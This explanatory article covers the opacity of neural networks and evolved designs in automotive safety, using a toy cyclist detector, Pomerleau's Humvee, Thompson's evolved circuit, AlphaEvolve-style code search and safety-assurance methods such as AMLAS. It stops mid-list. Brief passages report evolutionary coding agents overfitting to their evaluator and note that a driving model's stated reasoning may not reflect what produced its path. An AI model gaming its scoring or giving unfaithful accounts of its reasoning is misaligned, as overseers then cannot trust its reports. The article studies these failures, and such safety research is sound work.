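# Opacity of neural networks and genetic algorithms: inspecting learned driving and perception models for safety

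## How a model learns to recognise a cyclist, and why it stores no reasons

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that no person chose. Engineers design its structure as layers of simple arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training then adjusts the numbers until the program gives the right answers on a large set of examples. A genetic algorithm instead makes random changes to a population of candidate designs and keeps the ones that score well. Both methods can produce things that work better than anything people have written by hand, but they don't produce an explanation of how those things work.

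This condition is called opacity. Someone with full access to an opaque system can read every calculation in it and still be unable to tell why it gave a particular output. This may not matter much in a program that recommends films, but a car may rely on a network to identify whether a shape at the edge of the picture is a cyclist, and whoever has to approve the car needs grounds for expecting the network to be right about the next cyclist as well as the last thousand. Interpretability is the study of what such models compute internally, in terms people can understand. Most of its methods are recent, but engineers who worked on safety-critical software were already complaining about opacity in the mid-1990s.

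### A readable rule and an unreadable detector

Suppose a programmer writes a cyclist detector by hand. Its main rule is to report a cyclist if there are two wheels close together and a person above them. The program misses a cyclist whose back wheel is behind a parked van, so the programmer reruns it on the same picture and prints a log of each step. The log shows that the program found one wheel, the two-wheel condition failed, and the output was "no cyclist". From this, the programmer can see the whole reason for the miss and what to change.

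Programs of this sort also have limits. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, sets out the common view that logic-based systems are easier to inspect than statistical ones because every statement in them has a precise meaning. It then questions whether this remains true of larger systems, since 200 rules may be easy to follow but 100,000 perhaps not. The cyclist rule has a more immediate problem. It refers to wheels, but a camera delivers brightness values. Somebody would have to write further rules that turn those values into wheels at dusk, in rain, and from behind, where a bicycle shows a thin upright line and no circles. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, published in October 2016, reports the view of computer scientists that some transparent techniques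 do well on problems already described as abstract facts, but less well at extracting those facts from raw data. Recognising a cyclist is almost entirely a matter of such extraction, so developers turned to networks that learn it.

A working detector takes in hundreds of thousands of pixel values. The toy network below takes in four, x1 to x4, each giving the brightness of one patch of a picture from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real network.

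h1 = ReLU(0.9x1 − 0.4x2 + 0.3x3 − 0.2x4)

h2 = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.8x2 + 0.6x3 + 0.1x4)

score = 1.2h1 + 1.5h2 − 1.5

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. h1 and h2 are the network's hidden units, and the value that a unit takes for a particular picture is its activation. The eleven constants (eight that multiply the inputs, two that multiply the units, and the −1.5 at the end) are the weights. Strictly, the −1.5 is a "bias", but training adjusts it in the same way as the rest. A last formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a score of zero gives exactly one half.

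A picture with the values (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5) gives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.9 in the first unit and −0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.55 in the second. The score is 1.08 + 0.825 − 1.5 = 0.405, which gives a probability of 0.60. A detector that reports a cyclist whenever the probability is above one half would report one here. A second picture is the same except that its third patch is darker, at 0.4 instead of 1.

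| Quantity | x3 = 1 | x3 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| h2 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| score | 0.405 | −0.351 |
| probability of a cyclist | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The detector no longer reports a cyclist. The score has fallen by 0.756, of which 0.216 came through the first unit and 0.540 through the second, and anyone can check this by hand. This trace is more complete than the log of the hand-written program, but no step in it refers to a wheel. The third patch might be where a rim catches the light, or it might be a strip of pale road that happened to lie under most of the cyclists in the training pictures. The weights would be 0.3 and 0.6 in either case. The probability of 0.60 does not help either, because it gives a degree of confidence but no grounds for it. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, written in 2016 after a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot,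 made the same point, that engineers can build a network that rates its own confidence in an answer and still have trouble taking it apart to find out how it reached that answer.

### Where the weights come from

Training begins with random weights, so the first outputs are useless. The training procedure runs a picture labelled by a person through the network and computes an error, a single number that grows as the output gets further from the label. It then computes the gradient, which lists the rate at which the error would change if each weight alone changed slightly. Backpropagation uses calculus to compute these rates efficiently, working backwards from the output through the layers. Finally, the procedure changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and moves on to the next picture.

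The toy detector is small enough to follow through two such steps. Suppose the weights have the values above partway through training, and the next picture is (1, 0.5, 1, 0.5), labelled "cyclist", which counts as 1. The detector's output was 0.60. With the usual error measure for yes-or-no questions, the error is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and the rate at which it changes with the score is the output minus the label, −0.40. The rate for a weight further back is found by multiplying along the path from the score to that weight. For the weight of 0.6 that leads from x3 into h2, the rate is −0.40 × 1.5 × 1 = −0.60, so raising the weight would lower the error. The procedure raises it by a tenth of 0.60, to 0.66. It adjusts the other ten weights at the same time, each according to its own rate, and the detector would now give the same picture a probability of 0.70.

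The next picture shows a pushchair, with the values (0, 1, 1, 0) and the label 0 for "no cyclist". The sum inside the first unit is slightly negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the weights leading into that unit don't change. The second unit is strongly active, and the detector gives the pushchair a 0.69 probability of being a cyclist, a worse mistake than before. The correction reduces the weight from x3 into h2 from 0.66 to about 0.55, below its starting value. The pushchair's probability drops to 0.57, but the cyclist picture depends on the same weight, so its probability also falls back, from 0.70 to 0.62.

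A full training run repeats this over a very large collection of pictures, usually many times. By the end, the weight between x3 and h2 is a running total of small corrections, each calculated from values of the other weights that have since changed. No step in this process produces a reason why a picture shows a cyclist, so the finished file contains none.

### Why no chain of reasoning should be expected

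The error depends only on the network's output and the label. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training pictures therefore have the same error, even if they arrive at those outputs in different ways, so the training procedure cannot favour the one whose grounds a person would endorse.

Scientific American describes how Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into this problem in 1991. He had fitted a Humvee, a military vehicle, with a camera and a small neural network. On each trip he drove for a few minutes while the network trained on what he did, and then let it steer. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. It turned out that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to work out where the road went. On the earlier stretches the grass and the road presumably ran side by side,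 so following either gave the same training error. Pomerleau found the cause by showing the network many different images and watching how its responses changed, not by reading its weights.

Another obstacle is that the network spreads what it has learned over many weights. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, compared this in Scientific American to remembering a phone number: the first digit is probably in a bunch of connections in the brain, near the other digits, but there is no particular place where it is stored. In the toy example, the effect of the third patch runs through both hidden units, and each unit also carries the effects of the other three patches. *Explanation from Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Corbett-Clark, 1998), describes the same problem for the boundary between classes. A trained classifier separates cyclists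 from everything else, but its weights define that boundary only implicitly and are not easy to analyse.

The detector's task does not determine its individual weights. Doubling the four weights that lead into h1 and halving the 1.2 that leads out of it doubles the activation of h1 but leaves its contribution to the score unchanged, so the detector gives the same output for every possible picture. The 0.9 in front of x1 is therefore not a fact about cyclists, since 1.8 would work equally well with the other weights adjusted this way. Whatever the network has learned lies in how the weights work together, but a person reading down the list sees them one at a time.

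A hidden unit often stands for nothing that has a name. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell looked at a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its hidden units did not divide the task into parts such as a closed loop, a horizontal bar or a diagonal stroke, as a human designer probably would. Hidden units need only be useful in combination, and one unit may well respond to several unrelated things. Experiments in 2014 by Jeff Clune's team at the University of Wyoming suggest that this mismatch with human categories can extend to a network's final answer. The team found images that look to people like noise or abstract patterns but that networks put into familiar classes with high confidence. The networks classified wiggly lines as a starfish, and black and yellow stripes as a school bus. Networks trained on different collections of pictures gave the same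 responses, so this was hardly an accident of one training run.

Size makes all of this worse, and it does so in a particular way. With enough patience a person can understand the toy completely. While both hidden units are active, the whole detector reduces to one line:

score = 0.33x1 + 0.72x2 + 1.26x3 − 0.09x4 − 1.5

Each unit is either active or at zero, so there are four combinations, each with a plain formula like this. Together, the four formulas describe the network completely. With a hundred hidden units, the number of combinations can be as high as 2^100, about 10^30. Real networks never use most of them, but no one could list the ones they do use. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that a formula from Eureqa, a program he built with Michael Schmidt to find short formulas in data, usually has a dozen adjustable numbers, while a neural network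 has millions. Reading ten million weights at one per second would take nearly four months without a break and would teach the reader almost nothing about cyclists. The inputs to a real network are also harder to interpret than the four patches in the example, which can be named, because one pixel among hundreds of thousands means something different in every picture.

### The comparison with human skill

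People also do things correctly without being able to say how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on this, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars to that side, and Polanyi worked out that to stay up at a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Practically no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help anybody ride. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique in Paris, told Scientific American something similar about medicine. A doctor will give some reasons for a diagnosis, he said, but becoming a good doctor takes twenty years because the information is not just in books.

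Baldi concludes from such cases that scientists should worry less about black boxes, since everyone trusts a brain whose workings they do not know. This seems right as a reply to the demand that *every* competent system be able to explain itself, but it is a much weaker reason to trust a particular network on the road. A driving examiner who watches a candidate give way to one cyclist can assume a great deal about how that candidate will treat a cyclist in a yellow cape, because the examiner has long experience of other human beings. Pomerleau had also watched his network steer correctly, but he could not assume that it had been steering by the road.

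A harder case arises when a network detects a real pattern that people have not noticed. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, asked readers of Scientific American to imagine a network trained on old mammograms, each labelled with whether the woman later developed breast cancer. The network might pick up signs of risk that no doctor has ever described. It could then correctly identify a healthy-looking patient as at risk, but she would still have to decide on surgery without knowing what the risk factor was.

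### Secrecy, lack of training, and the method itself

Burrell's article, the standard source for the distinction, separates three reasons people call a system opaque. The first is that a company or government deliberately keeps the workings secret. MIT Technology Review noted that Tesla, at the time of the 2016 crash, had not disclosed precisely how Autopilot worked. The second is that the workings are open but the reader lacks the training to follow them. A judge might get nothing from a printout of the hand-written cyclist program, although any programmer could explain it in an afternoon. The third is that the method calculates over a huge number of quantities in a way that does not match how people reason, so even experts with full access cannot follow it.

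The three kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court or regulator can order disclosure, and an agency can hire engineers, but neither step addresses opacity that comes from the method. A law that obliged a manufacturer to publish all its weights would not solve the toy's problem. In practice the three kinds mix, so an investigator who gets no answer from a manufacturer may not be able to tell whether the firm is withholding the reason or does not have it.

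### What the early safety writers claimed

Michie (1985), a pioneer of British AI research, made this complaint earlier about a chess program by Ken Thompson that used no neural network and had learned nothing from examples. The program looked up its moves in an enormous table of ready-made answers. Its play was inscrutable to the people using it because the table gave right answers without reasons.

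The opacity of neural networks became a problem for engineers who had to certify systems that used them. Morgan and Austin (1995), of the University of York, wrote in *Safety critical neural networks* that there were no trusted techniques for allowing networks into safety-critical systems, and no way to specify a network without leaving room for misinterpretation. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Whitby (1996) compared networks and genetic algorithms with the older AI of search programs and hand-built knowledge. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he argued that the older kind's safety problems were insignificant compared with those of the newer kind, because the newer software seems "often almost by definition" to be inscrutable. He wrote that one can test it on a number of cases and know that it works, but typically will never know exactly how. MIRI also quotes a 1999 conference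 paper by D. M. Rodvold on developing networks for critical uses. Rodvold makes the narrower and more defensible claim that developers generally learn little about why a network produced a certain result by inspecting its weights, connections and other defining numbers.

The fullest argument of the period again came from York, in Kurd and Kelly's 2003 paper *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. It explained that opacity blocks hazard analysis, which safety engineers carry out before approving ordinary software. They go through the program's functions one by one and ask what would happen if each failed to run or gave a wrong result. This is straightforward for the hand-written detector. If the part that finds wheels returns nothing, the program misses the cyclist and the car does not brake. A typical network has no such list of functions. In Kurd and Kelly's words,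 networks "scatter their functional behaviour" around the weights, so the engineer can only test inputs and outputs. Test results can show high performance, but they cannot show that somebody has identified the hazards and dealt with them. Kurd and Kelly thought this was why safety-critical industries typically confined networks to giving advice. Kurd repeated the diagnosis in 2005, and MIRI quotes that later wording.

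Opacity is a separate problem from unpredictable training, though some early explanations linked them. Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, attribute the black-box reputation partly to the non-deterministic result of training. Two training runs can end in different weights, but once its weights are fixed, the toy detector gives the same output for the same picture every time, and its reasons are no easier to read. Unpredictable training is a problem for whoever has to approve a network that goes on learning in use.

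In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) told a symposium of safety engineers that it was still considered impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe in roles such as driving. They said a main problem was showing "how such networks arrive at a given conclusion". Yet in 2016 the Israeli firm Mobileye was already supplying carmakers with software that used neural networks to recognise vehicles, lane markings and road signs.

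### Unreadable does not mean unstructured

A network that correctly recognises cyclists in thousands of new pictures must contain something that varies with the presence of cyclists, or with things that go along with them. Pomerleau's network, for example, contained something that varied with grass. It had no label, but a series of well-chosen images revealed it. So the fact that nobody can read the reasons in the weights does not mean there is nothing in them to find, though the early writers sometimes come close to saying so, particularly Whitby with his "by definition".

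By the mid-2010s there was more direct evidence of structure inside networks. Vedaldi's group worked backwards from trained networks, reconstructing images from the networks' internal representations of them to see which properties were represented. Google researchers, including Michael Tyka, wrote Deep Dream, a program that alters any photograph step by step to raise the value of one chosen unit. With a unit for birds, birds began to appear in faces and buildings, which should not have happened if the network's insides were a formless mass of numbers. But Clune's team also searched for images that would raise the value of chosen units, and got the noise and the stripes. Both results are sound, and together they suggest that networks do have internal structure and that its borders often fall where people would not draw them.

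Rodvold's statement still holds, but Whitby's should be narrowed. A developer learns very little from reading the weights directly. Indirect methods might recover what the weights do, but each one has to be tested by experiment. Kurd and Kelly did not regard the difficulty as permanent. They hoped for networks with a different structure, for example one built from modules, in which the internal numbers would correspond to some describable function.

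### Faithful explanations, and three ways to build a driving system

Any such method ends in an explanation, which can be convincing and still wrong. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. If a passenger had asked Pomerleau before the bridge why the Humvee was bearing left, he could have answered, "Because the road bends left." That was true of the road, and a human driver would have said the same, but it would have been an unfaithful explanation because the network was following the grass. The usual way to expose such an answer is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing to see whether the output changes. If the steering goes wrong when the grass is painted out and the road is kept, the steering depended on the grass.

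How much there is to explain depends on how the engineers have divided up the work, and driving systems come in three main designs.

In a modular system, separate programs pass results to one another. A network finds objects in the camera picture and passes on a list of them, with entries such as "cyclist, 14 metres ahead, moving left". Other parts predict where everything on the list will go and plan a path, and some of these parts may be hand-written rules. The network that produces the list is as opaque as any other, but the list itself is in ordinary terms. After a near miss, an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on it and so work out which part to examine.

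An end-to-end model is a single trained model that turns sensor data into a planned path without hand-written stages in between. By 2016, when MIT Technology Review wrote about the question, researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia had demonstrated a vehicle that relied entirely on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Pomerleau's Humvee was an earlier system of a similar kind. If the training error measures only how far the planned path is from the one a human driver took, the model need not represent a cyclist as a cyclist anywhere inside, though it may if that helps it plan the path. Karl Iagnemma, who then ran the automated-taxi company nuTonomy, said such a system would be hard to interrogate because training produces "a fairly inscrutable function".

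A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a driving model built on a language model, a network that produces text. It outputs a path and can also write about the scene. The text it writes before or alongside the path is its stated reasoning, often called its chain of thought. It might read, "There is a cyclist ahead who may pull out, so slow down." Each line of the hand-written program's log recorded a step the program had to take to reach its answer. The VLA's text looks much like that log, but it is another output from the same sort of weights as the toy's, and training can make both the text and the path good without making the path depend on the text. To test whether the path depends on the text, an engineer could remove the cyclist from the text, leave the camera image unchanged, and see whether the car still slows down.

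## Why designs produced by genetic algorithms are hard to read

A genetic algorithm has even less information to work with than backpropagation, because it gets only one score for each whole candidate. John Holland invented the method in the 1960s and developed it with his students at the University of Michigan. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) explains it with eight-bit strings, where a string's score, called its fitness, is the number of ones in it.

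The computer first makes a population of random strings, four in Mitchell's example. It then picks parents at random, with each string's chance of selection proportional to its fitness. Most pairs of parents undergo crossover, in which the computer cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the ends. In the example, 11101110 and 00110100 swap everything after the first bit and become 10110100 and 01101110. A second pair, 11101110 and 00100000, by chance skips crossover and passes on exact copies. Mutation then gives each bit a small chance of flipping, and here it changes one bit in each of two offspring. The four offspring replace the old population, and the cycle starts again.

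| First population | Fitness | Second population | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000110 | 2 | 10110000 | 3 |
| 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 |
| 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 |
| 00110100 | 3 | 01101110 | 5 |

The best string is no longer in the population, but the average fitness has risen from 3 to 3.5, and enough repetitions will produce a string of eight ones. Realistic runs use longer strings and larger populations, and typically last 50 to 500 generations or more.

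A fitness of 6 measures how well a string does but doesn't include any information about how it does it. That hardly matters in this example, because anyone can count ones. But if the string describes a circuit or a controller, the computer has to run the whole design and measure the result. Changes that raise the score tend to survive whatever the reason, and no step of the cycle records why they helped.

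### A formula that is nearly half dead

John Koza developed genetic programming, a branch of genetic algorithms in which the candidates are programs or formulas. The user supplies the pieces, such as the four arithmetic operations and the names of the inputs, and the computer assembles them at random. It measures each candidate's fitness by running it on cases with known answers. Crossover swaps a piece of one formula for a piece of another, so the offspring can be longer than either parent.

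Suppose an engineer wants a formula for the distance in which a car can stop, given its speed v and a constant deceleration a. She supplies +, −, *, /, v and a, along with twenty measured stops, and after some generations the best candidate is this (invented) one:

(v*v)/(a+a) + (v−v)*a

At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², the first part gives 100/10 and the second gives 0 × 5, so the answer is 10 metres, which is correct. Since v−v is always zero, the formula reduces to the textbook v²/2a, and six of its thirteen symbols have no effect on the result.

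The dead part survives because it has no effect on the score, and it can also grow. If a crossover replaced the last a with an expression a thousand symbols long, the answer would still be 10 metres, while almost any change to the first part would make the answer wrong. A formula with a lot of dead material therefore has a better chance of passing on its working part intact. Dead material is also rarely as obvious as v−v. It may be two long branches that cancel, or a branch for a condition that never arose in the measured stops. An engineer who deletes that branch because it made no difference in testing may be deleting the part that deals with ice.

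According to Mitchell, genetic programming tends to produce lengthy, tangled programs in which a working core is surrounded by pieces that contribute nothing. She says that finding this core by hand usually takes a lot of work and is "sometimes almost impossible".

Reading an evolved formula can be worth the trouble. If all twenty stops had been on dry road, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the formula v*v/10 would also have had a perfect score. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², it gives a stopping distance of 10 metres for a car travelling at 10 m/s, which actually needs 50. More tests on dry road would not have exposed the error, but anyone who reads the formula can see that the deceleration, a, is missing. Mitchell complained that researchers had reported too little about how evolved programs performed on cases that weren't used to calculate their fitness.

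Short candidates can be unreadable too. Mitchell and her colleagues evolved rules for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and all update together in steps. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. These seven cells have 128 possible combinations of states, so the entire design is a table of 128 bits. The task was to turn the whole row on if most cells started on, and off if most started off. Most of the 300 runs produced a crude strategy that expanded any large enough block of cells in one particular state. One such rule got about 90 per cent of the cases right during evolution. On a harder, unbiased sample, it got 65 per cent right with 149 cells and 50 per cent with 999, which is no better than chance.

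A few runs produced much better rules, the best of which still got 71 per cent right with 999 cells. Mitchell says that the program such a rule carries out is almost impossible to extract from the bits of its table. But when her colleagues plotted the whole row over time, they found regions of simple pattern separated by moving boundaries, which carried information about local majorities across the row. One colleague, Rajarshi Das, then used this analysis to design a rule by hand that slightly outperformed the best one previously known.

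### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit whose diagram left out part of what made it work. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a chip with an array of small cells that software can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, configured by 1,800 bits. Many people thought this could not be done, because the circuit had no clock or external timing components, and the periods of the tones are about a hundred thousand times longer than the few nanoseconds each cell takes to react.

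The population had fifty members. For each one, a desktop computer configured the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and based the fitness on the difference in average output voltage between the tones. The best member of the first generation put out 5 volts regardless of the tone. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

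Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half the cells and wires. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and released a cell if performance dropped. This left 32 working cells. Some of them were not on any path to the output, yet fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram.

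The circuit also depended on its temperature and on where it was placed on which chip. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker to the wrong voltage. When he moved the design to another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population worked almost perfectly in the new region, and a further hundred generations of evolution restored full performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

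Thompson scored every candidate in the same corner of one chip, so the evolved circuit could come to rely on anything that stayed constant there, much as Pomerleau's network relied on roadside grass. Human designers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how they interact, so that they can understand each one. Thompson deliberately imposed no such restriction. To make the circuit less dependent on one chip and its conditions, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. That might well produce a dependable circuit, but there is no reason to expect it to be easier to read.

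Later bench work explained much of the circuit's behavior. The disconnected cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and interfering with the cells changed small delays. The origin of the timing remained unexplained, because neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced it.

### Evolution in the training of a cyclist detector

Driving companies have used evolution in a more limited role. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes experiments by the self-driving car company Waymo and the AI company DeepMind on a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Training results depend on settings that engineers normally choose by experience, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights (0.1 in the previous section's toy detector).

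Population-based training starts many networks with random settings and trains them side by side in the ordinary way. Every 15 minutes, the system compares them on examples held out of the training set. It replaces a weak network with a copy of a stronger one, including what the stronger one has learned, and slightly mutates the copy's settings before training continues. Replacing networks during training favours those that do well early over those that would do better in the end, so the researchers also divided the population into groups that competed only among themselves.

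The aim was for the network to find more than 99 per cent of real pedestrians (its recall) while drawing fewer boxes around things that are not road users (false positives). Chen reports that it produced 24 per cent fewer false positives than the hand-tuned equivalent and that recall remained high. This is the company's own account, and it gives no absolute counts.

The evolved part of the result is a schedule of settings that an engineer can read. It might show a high learning rate at first and a lower one later, but it contains nothing about cyclists. Evolution decides which networks go on training, but gradient descent sets their weights, so the finished detector is as opaque as one trained with settings that a person chose. A recall of 99 per cent can still leave one person in a hundred undetected, and neither the schedule nor the percentage shows what the missed people have in common.

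Fleming and Purshouse (2002), quoted by MIRI, raised a separate objection to evolutionary methods in safety-critical work. They warned that because the search is partly random, it isn't guaranteed to produce a result good enough for use. At Waymo, the search ends before the network goes into a car, so engineers can test the network and reject it if it isn't good enough.

### Evolved programs that people can read

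Whitby's remark about inscrutability doesn't fit some of the best-known examples of evolved software. Mitchell describes a program that Koza evolved to stack lettered blocks so that they spell "universal". The process began with 300 random programs, and by generation 10 it had produced one that succeeded from all 166 starting arrangements. This program moves blocks from the stack to the table until the stack is empty, then moves the next needed block to the stack until none is needed. A reader can see that this works from arrangements nobody tried, and also that it wastes effort by dismantling stacks that were already correct. The one puzzling feature is an equality test that joins the two halves of the program. The program never uses the result of the test, which only makes the two halves run in order.

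However, Koza had supplied "next needed block" as a ready-made piece. Mitchell reports that O'Reilly and Oppacher had only limited success when they tried to evolve a sorting program from more elementary pieces.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies evolution to ordinary source code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of the better ones, and a user-provided evaluator scores the results. Open-source systems of the same kind include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the one described in *CodeEvolve* (2025). Because a language model has learned from code that people wrote, its changes are more likely than random swaps to look like a programmer's. Engineers can read the winning program, run parts of it separately and change them.

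Readers of an evolved program may still have trouble saying why it won. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on 16 tasks. They point out that a better score can come from a new method, a recombination of ideas the language model already had, the retuning of an existing method, or overfitting to the evaluator. Retuning was the most common type of edit. On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically had 1.7 times as many numerical constants as the starting program, but only 1.3 times as many lines. If a constant is there only because it raised the score, a reader can learn no more from it than from a weight in a neural network.

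The edit history does not follow a line of reasoning either. About 30 per cent of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. ShinkaEvolve also overfitted on one programming-contest problem, improving its public score while losing 1,610 rating points on the private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore built a tool that removes components, retunes constants and reruns the evaluator to test claims about why a program improved.

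### Form, size and a reward for simplicity

A design's readability depends first on how it is encoded. Thirteen symbols of arithmetic are easy to simplify, but a 128-bit rule table is not, and the 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit could not be understood separately from the physical chip. Size also matters, because even plain arithmetic becomes unmanageable when it contains thousands of symbols in dead branches, which have no effect on the result.

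The third influence is the fitness score, which the user can change. Suppose the engineer deducts 0.01 for every symbol in a stopping-distance formula. With all twenty stops correct, the thirteen-symbol version scores 19.87 and the seven-symbol version 19.93, so removing the dead part now raises the score. The deduction has to be small. At four points per symbol, the correct short formula would score −8. The single symbol v, which happens to be right at 10 m/s and 5 m/s², would beat it with −3 even if it failed on the other nineteen stops. Measuring length does not by itself make the winner short. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to encryption software, describes program length and code complexity as measures for keeping the population varied.

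Choosing a good score can take a long time. The mathematical experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. For a cyclist detector, choosing the form of the design is even harder. A short evolved rule about wheels and riders would be easy to read, but someone has to supply a component that recognizes wheels, and if the input comes from a camera, that component would probably be a trained network.

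## What a safety assessor has to establish about a learned model

Before a car with a trained cyclist detector goes on public roads, a safety assessor has to judge whether it is safe enough. The assessor may work for the manufacturer, a testing company or a government authority. The usual assessment methods assume that people wrote the software and that one engineer can check what another meant by it.

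### Tracing a requirement

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. Its process starts from a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a cyclist. Engineers grade the risk from A (lowest) to D (highest) and write a requirement to control it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the standard's software process as a V. Engineers work down one side, turning the requirement into a design and the design into code. They then work up the other side, testing the pieces of code, the pieces together, and finally the whole system, each against the matching level of the design.

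Tracing requirements to code works well for a hand-written cyclist detector. The requirement might be to report every cyclist within 40 metres. The design splits that into finding wheels, finding a person and checking their positions, and a reviewer can point to the lines that do each job. The reviewer can also spot requirements that nobody has implemented and question lines that serve no requirement. When a test fails, an engineer can trace the failure to the line at fault.

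A learned detector also has code, and a reviewer can check that it multiplies, adds and applies ReLU correctly. But no line of that code implements "detect cyclists", and the same code with different weights would detect sheep. The weights implement cyclist detection, and a reviewer can't match any part of them with wheels or a rider. Kurd and Kelly's hazard analysis failed at the same point.

The requirement is also less definite than it looks. In the hand-written program, the programmer had to decide what counts as a cyclist. With a learned detector, the people who label the training pictures decide in each picture whether to include someone pushing a bicycle or a child on a balance bike, and they may disagree. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers often treat requirements as implicitly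 encoded in the data. Developers then do not have to define a cyclist, but this approach works badly for rare events, which include most of the dangerous ones.

Opacity is one of four safety problems with learned software in a list that Atakishiyev and colleagues adopt. The other three, which even a perfectly readable network could have, are training that can produce different results from the same data, examples that leave out dangerous situations, and error rates that may not hold on the road.

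### Tracing to data instead of code

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, still traces safety requirements, but to data and tests. In one of its examples, the vehicle must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position when it is 50 metres away. For the network, this means that the boxes it draws may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. This leads to requirements on the data, such as a rule that labellers record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway.

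Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, carried this through for a complete system and published everything. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network examines the camera picture to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for nothing, which the driver has no chance to counteract. From these hazards the team derived numerical targets for the network:

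| Property | Target |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians within 80 m | 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% |
| False pedestrians per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% |
| Five-image sequences with no pedestrian missed more than once | 99% |
| Error in a pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm |
| Images processed per second | at least 10 |

The camera takes ten pictures a second, so a network with a miss rate of 7 per cent still gets many chances to see the same person. Repeated misses of the same person matter more than single ones, and the target for five-image sequences addresses them. If every picture carried an independent 7 per cent chance of a miss, only about 96 per cent of sequences would pass, and the miss rate would have to fall to about 3 per cent to reach the target. In reality the misses are unlikely to be independent, since whatever confuses the network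 in one picture is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

The team then drew up a table linking four of these six targets to requirements on the data. The 50-centimetre limit, for instance, leads to requirements on the accuracy of the labels. The other two targets, on five-image sequences and on speed, have no data requirements. An assessor can trace the links from the hazard to the pictures and confirm that the team collected pictures of pedestrians in many poses and sizes, but this doesn't establish what the network learned from them.

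### A safety case for the cyclist detector

Assessors bring requirements, data and test results together in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a car that drives itself on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and under street lighting, but not in snow. Engineers call such limits the operational design domain. The top claim for the detector might be that, within these limits, it finds cyclists reliably enough for the car to pose no unreasonable risk to them. The manufacturer could support this with five narrower claims:

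- The training data represent the cyclists the car will meet.
- The detector meets its targets in the stated conditions.
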